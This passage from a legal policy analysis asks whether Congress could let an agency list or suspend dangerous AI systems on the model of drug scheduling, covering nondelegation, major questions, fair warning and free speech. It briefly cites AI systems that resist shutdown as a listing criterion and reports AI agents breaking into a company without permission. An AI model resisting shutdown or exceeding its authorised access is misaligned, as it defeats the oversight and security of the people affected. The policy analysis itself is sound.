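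| Expert input | HHS evaluation, with a veto | Scientific panel can issue alerts, no veto | Energy Department tests; outside assessors where feasible | Advisory board, no veto described | Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| Speed | Months or years; one or two months in an emergency | Two weeks to notify; at least three months to change a threshold | As fast as Congress passes a joint resolution | Pause starts at once; later decisions depend on the department | Yearly review, then legislation |
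| Review | Hearing and appeals court for ordinary rules | New assessment after six months; EU courts | Congress votes on any new definition | Not described | Legislature considers each recommendation |
| What follows | Registration, quotas and criminal penalties | Risk management, fines, possible withdrawal | Compulsory testing; fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing | Ban, charters, up to 20 years in prison | Published safety plans, incident reports and civil penalties |

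## Can Congress give an agency the power to ban AI systems this way?

Congress probably can, if a statute clearly grants the power and limits it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the DEA's emergency scheduling power in 1991, and it has not struck down a statute for giving an agency too much legislative power since 1935. The greatest uncertainty is free speech, because AI models produce text. Drug law doesn't address this question, since drugs are not a form of expression.

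### The Euphoria case

In 1987 the DEA issued a temporary order against 4-methylaminorex, a stimulant known as Euphoria. While the order was in force, agents with a search warrant found a working laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. A jury convicted the couple, and they received sentences of 42 and 27 months, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Touby*.

The Toubys argued that only Congress could make Euphoria illegal. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not hand that power to another branch. Their lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the temporary scheduling law gave the Attorney General "unchecked power".

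The Court disagreed in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Congress may leave decisions to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court had already accepted phrases as loose as "excessive profits" and "public interest", and the Toubys conceded that "imminent hazard to the public safety" was such a principle. But they wanted a stricter test for rules that people can go to prison for breaking.

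The Court did not decide whether the Constitution requires a stricter test, because it thought the CSA would pass one. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed to the limits on the Attorney General's emergency power, such as the three factors and the 30-day notice. He must also make the usual Schedule I findings about abuse, medical use and safety, and the government accepted that this requirement applies in an emergency.

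The Toubys also objected that the same official could ban a drug and then prosecute people for making it. O'Connor replied that the separation of powers concerns the three branches of government, not how Congress divides work inside one of them. HHS's veto over ordinary scheduling is therefore Congress's policy choice, and an AI statute could leave out a similar veto without breaking this rule.

Finally, the Toubys complained that the CSA bars courts from reviewing a temporary order. The Court held that the bar only postpones review until the DEA makes a permanent rule, and that a defendant can challenge the order at trial in the meantime.

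Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, agreed with the result but thought the statute would be unconstitutional without that chance to challenge the order at trial. He also warned that due process may limit how far one official can combine prosecution with other functions. The Toubys did not raise that argument, so an AI developer still could.

A challenge at trial is poor protection for an honest business, because someone must first break the order and risk prison. A drug maker with a secret laboratory already takes that risk, but an AI company would almost certainly obey a mistaken order and lose its customers.

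### Where the Attorney General's drug powers stop

Fifteen years later, in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Court refused to let the Attorney General use the CSA to decide what counts as proper medicine. Oregon allowed doctors to prescribe lethal doses of controlled drugs to terminally ill patients who asked for them. In 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft declared that helping someone die was not a "legitimate medical purpose", so a doctor who wrote such a prescription could lose the right to prescribe controlled drugs.

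The Court ruled six to three against Ashcroft. Congress had described in detail how the Attorney General may schedule a drug or cancel a doctor's registration, and had left medical judgments largely to HHS. The majority did not believe that Congress had also implicitly given him the much greater power to outlaw a whole medical practice. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that Ashcroft had read the words naturally, since medicine is ordinarily meant to heal people.

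Scalia's reading of the phrase is plausible, but the majority had the better argument about who should decide. An AI agency would face the same limit. If Congress let the agency list systems that can attack power grids, the agency could not use that power to ban a model for giving bad medical advice or replacing office workers.

### How much discretion can Congress give away?

The Court confirmed the intelligible-principle test in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A 1996 law requires telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much they pay. A non-profit group, Consumers' Research, argued that this amounted to letting an agency set a tax. The Court upheld the law 6–3 because Congress had made clear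 the general policy and the limits of the FCC's authority.

The 1996 law describes the subsidised service as an "evolving level" of technology, and the challengers said this let the FCC redefine its own job. In the ruling, Justice Elena Kagan called the flexibility nearly inevitable, because a programme that promised everyone a landline would soon have become obsolete. The FCC may subsidise new services only if they are essential, affordable and already in wide use. By the same reasoning, an AI agency could keep replacing its tests as long as the statute specified the harms to test for.

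Kagan also said that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's decisions will "affect the entire national economy" than when they settle a narrow technical point. The Yale Journal on Regulation suggests that lower courts may develop this idea further. The idea would matter a great deal for AI, because an order stopping the largest models would affect far more people than the order against Euphoria did.

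Commentators disagree about how much of a threat the nondelegation doctrine is. A Harvard Law Review commentary, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls it "remarkably lax". The Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both in 1935. One statute let the President ban certain oil shipments without saying when he should do so, and the other let him approve codes of conduct for whole industries with almost no standards. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, an essay published by the Cato Institute, replies that no precedent prevents the Court from striking down another law. That is true, and three justices wanted to do so in 2025, but the other six did not, and Congress can reasonably plan on that basis.

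The FCC case also limits the role of private companies. The Court allowed a private company to prepare the financial estimates for the phone subsidies because the FCC has the final say. In 1936 the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers make rules for their competitors. An AI agency could therefore rely on tests by Apollo Research or METR, but a statute that let a private verifier or a group of developers decide which rival models to ban would risk being struck down.

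Justice Brett Kavanaugh also warned against Congress giving broad power to independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot freely dismiss. He thinks this is a serious constitutional problem because voters cannot hold anyone responsible for the agencies' decisions. An agency and a technical body that both answer to the president, as the DEA and HHS do, would avoid his objection. But a president who wanted to punish a particular company could then pressure both.

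### Does the CSA itself delegate too much?

Pennington and Zorn (2023) argue in *The Controlled Substances Act* that Congress unconstitutionally gave the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs power over American law through section 811(d)(1), the CSA's treaty exception. Both bodies help determine which drugs the treaties cover.

Pennington and Zorn's argument does not apply to ordinary or temporary scheduling, where an American official makes the decision. A defender of section 811(d)(1) could add that the United States chose to join the treaties, and that the Attorney General still chooses the schedule. But he cannot simply reject a binding international decision, whereas the FCC can reject its private company's estimates. Pennington and Zorn have the better argument on that point, although no Supreme Court decision adopts it.

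They are litigators who represent clients in drug cases. The argument might not help everyone in the cannabis business, because the April 2026 rule on medical marijuana relies on section 811(d)(1) and might be invalid if a court struck that provision down.

They also hoped that new justices would revive the nondelegation doctrine. They mentioned Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, both of whom voted to uphold the FCC scheme two years later.

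An AI treaty could raise the same problem if an international body could add systems to an American list automatically. Congress could instead require the agency to begin a proceeding within days of an international decision and then make its own findings. The United States would react more slowly, and might break a treaty promise if the agency decided against a ban, but a ban would be much easier to defend in an American court.

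### Major questions and the end of deference

Even if a statute is valid under the nondelegation doctrine, it may not authorise what an agency does under it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts assume that Congress has not given an agency power over a matter of great economic or political importance unless the statute clearly grants it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on this doctrine to reject an Environmental Protection Agency plan to move electricity production from coal to cleaner sources. Congress had told the agency to choose the "best system of emission reduction", but the Court did not think those words allowed the agency to restructure the energy market.

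Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are certain that the doctrine would apply to a licensing system for advanced AI. They think existing laws are too weak a basis for one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, cannot punish anyone, and the Defense Production Act helps the president obtain scarce goods, not stop people from releasing software.

The Supreme Court's tariff ruling shows the danger of relying on an old emergency law. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs. President Trump had cited an influx of fentanyl to justify some of the tariffs, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). The vote was six to three, but *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against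 Trump tariffs* (King, Farah and Clark, 2026) reports that only three of the conservative justices found a violation of the major questions doctrine.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that emergencies and foreign affairs are not exceptions to the doctrine, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme court strikes down tariffs* (2026). The three justices appointed by Democrats agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but joined a different part of his opinion, about the statute's wording. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented, had written in 2025 that the doctrine does not belong in national security cases. Neither view had a majority, so Congress should not count on a court to excuse vague wording on the grounds that AI is a security matter.

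*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended Chevron deference, was about a rule that made fishing companies pay for government-required observers on their boats. The Court told judges to decide for themselves where the limits of an agency's power lie. Judges may still find an agency's reading of a statute persuasive, especially if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time.

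But the Court acknowledged that Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term or fill in details. Judges then check whether the agency has stayed within that authority and reasoned properly. If Congress wrote only "dangerous capability" into a statute, a judge could end up defining the term, whereas directing the agency to define it within stated limits would leave more of that decision to people who test models.

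### A delegation clause for AI

Congress could combine these lessons in a clause like the following plain-language sketch, which does not come from any bill.

1. The agency may list an AI system only if substantial evidence shows that the system can cause mass deaths, disable essential services on a large scale or keep operating against human attempts to stop it, or can substantially help someone cause such harm.
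2. The agency must also find that a listing would substantially reduce the danger and that milder conditions would not.
3. A technical body in another department must review the evidence, and can block the listing if the evidence does not support these findings.
4. A listing may forbid anyone to train, run, copy or release the system without a licence. Congress intends this power to cover the most capable commercial systems, even if using it takes a product away from millions of customers or stops much of the industry's work.
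5. The agency may define the capabilities it measures and update its tests and thresholds, but it may not add new kinds of harm.
6. In an emergency, the agency may suspend a system immediately for 30 days. The suspension ends after that unless the agency has published its evidence and the technical body has confirmed it. The developer may go to court at once.
7. A person commits a crime only by knowingly breaking a published listing, or a suspension order that the person has received.
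8. The agency may not list a system because of the opinions or subjects it expresses, and may not forbid anyone to publish research. It must justify every listing in court, and the court must decide quickly.

This clause probably states an intelligible principle. The harms are more specific than an "imminent hazard to the public safety", and the agency has to make findings, not just consider a list of factors. A challenger would reply that "a large scale" could mean one hospital chain or the whole power grid, and that a power over so much of the economy needs tighter limits. Congress could meet that objection with numerical thresholds, as in California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Thresholds would make the statute easier to defend, though the agency would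 still have to predict the size of a disaster that had not happened.

The sentence about millions of customers is meant to satisfy the major questions doctrine. Supporters of the doctrine would say that Congress should openly accept responsibility before an agency stops a large industry. But legislators often agree on a bill only because its wording is vague, and few will want to vote for a sentence that threatens products their constituents use. Removing the sentence to win votes might also remove the agency's power to ban a leading model.

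Even if Congress clearly grants an agency this power, the agency may not be able to use it quickly enough. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review an important federal rule before a public comment period of 30 to 60 days or more, then up to another 90 days to review it again afterward. An agency also needs approval before it can ask ten or more companies the same questions. The steps Mark and Scher list for this approval take up to 208 days, followed by a final review of up to 60 more. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from these procedures.

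An exemption makes sense for emergency suspensions and new versions of a test. It is harder to justify for a permanent listing, because public comments can expose weak evidence, as they did with kratom. Even with an exemption, courts would strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or could not explain its decision, so the agency would save little time by skipping the research.

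### Does the clause give fair warning?

A published list gives better warning than the "substantially similar" standard that troubled the judge in *Forbes*. The agency could identify a model's weights by a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, and anyone could check a copy against the list. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the list would also have to cover models made from the listed weights. The clause requires a knowing violation, as *McFadden* did for analogues. This requirement protects someone who downloads a renamed derivative in good faith.

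The clause is written so that training a model that turns out to be dangerous is not a crime, because imprisoning a developer for misjudging the model's abilities would be hard to reconcile with fair warning. The developer would commit a crime by continuing after the agency had listed the model. One objection is that a single completed training run may be enough to cause a disaster, so the listing could come too late.

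Congress could partly solve this by requiring a licence for any training run above a published compute threshold. Training without one would be a separate offence, and prosecutors would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

If Congress banned superintelligence in the statute itself, the nondelegation and major questions doctrines would not block the ban, because no agency would be making the decision. But fair warning would be a bigger problem, unless developers could get a ruling before training started.

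### When the thing on the list may be speech

Unlike the Toubys, whose case was about the drug Euphoria, an AI developer could claim that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers its code, its model and everything the model writes. Mark and Scher think the answer depends on which of these the government restricts.

| What the government restricts | Probably protected? | Mark and Scher's main reason |
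|---|---|---|
| Training algorithms | Yes | People write them, read them and discuss them with each other |
| Weights | No | They are instructions to a machine, and nobody can read them as ideas |
| Outputs | Yes, as the user's speech | A person can use a model to express something, and others have a right to hear it |
| Research papers | Yes, most strongly in universities | Courts have long protected academic freedom |

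The distinction between algorithms and weights draws on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an academic who wanted to publish encryption software. Courts protected his source code, which other programmers could read. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version that only a computer uses. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

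The distinction suits an AI schedule, which would mainly list weights. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose foundations serve a function even though the building as a whole may express something. They acknowledge the objection that a language model is harder to divide this way because its function is to produce language. In a 1983 case that would help developers, the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers, even though paper and ink are not speech. A court could likewise decide that banning the weights unlawfully restricts what millions of users can write with them.

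The government's best reply is that it wants to restrict a model's function rather than its expression. Courts have upheld limits on software that breaks copy protection and on files for making untraceable guns, even when they accepted that code can be expressive. If a court sees an AI listing as neutral about content, the government has to show that the listing substantially serves an important interest. If the listing targets particular content, the test is much stricter, and the government must show that the listing serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than necessary.

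A listing for hacking is therefore legally safer than one for political persuasion. Breaking into a power company would be illegal if a person did it, whereas persuasive leaflets written by a model are protected speech. Biological weapons are harder to classify, because the dangerous output may be a page of instructions. Mark and Scher think a restriction could survive the strict test anyway. They point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court let the government stop a group from training designated terrorist organisations in peaceful dispute resolution. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent.

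Licensing can also silence people through delay, because they need permission before speaking. If the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher say a licensing law needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify a refusal. The CSA's temporary orders would fail at least one of these requirements, because nobody can ask a court to review such an order directly. *Touby* allowed this for a drug, but the decision gives little reason to think a court would allow it for a system that people use to write and publish. The clause therefore lets a developer go to court as soon as the agency suspends its system.

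The same rule complicates the treatment of models made from a listed one. Drug-style caution would require the maker to prove that the danger is gone, but a court that regarded the model as protected would probably put the burden of proof on the agency. One workable arrangement is to require the maker to submit test results, then give the agency a short deadline to refuse the licence and defend its refusal.

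A total ban is legally riskier than a licence. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment covers AI, a ban on development could come close to a classic prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts almost never allow these. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government could not stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and one test from that case allows a prior restraint only if publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979, a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing what it described as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

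Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI. The attack on Hugging Face has since given the government evidence that AI agents can break into a company without permission. That evidence would help the government defend a listing for hacking, but an attack the company survived is weak proof that a future system would do irreparable damage.

The government would find it hardest to ban research that might lead to superintelligence. The CSA controls drugs and their ingredients, not the chemistry papers that explain how to make them. An AI agency could control chips, large training runs and weights in much the same way. But a new training method is an idea that can be published in a paper, so an agency that listed the method would be trying to ban the paper.
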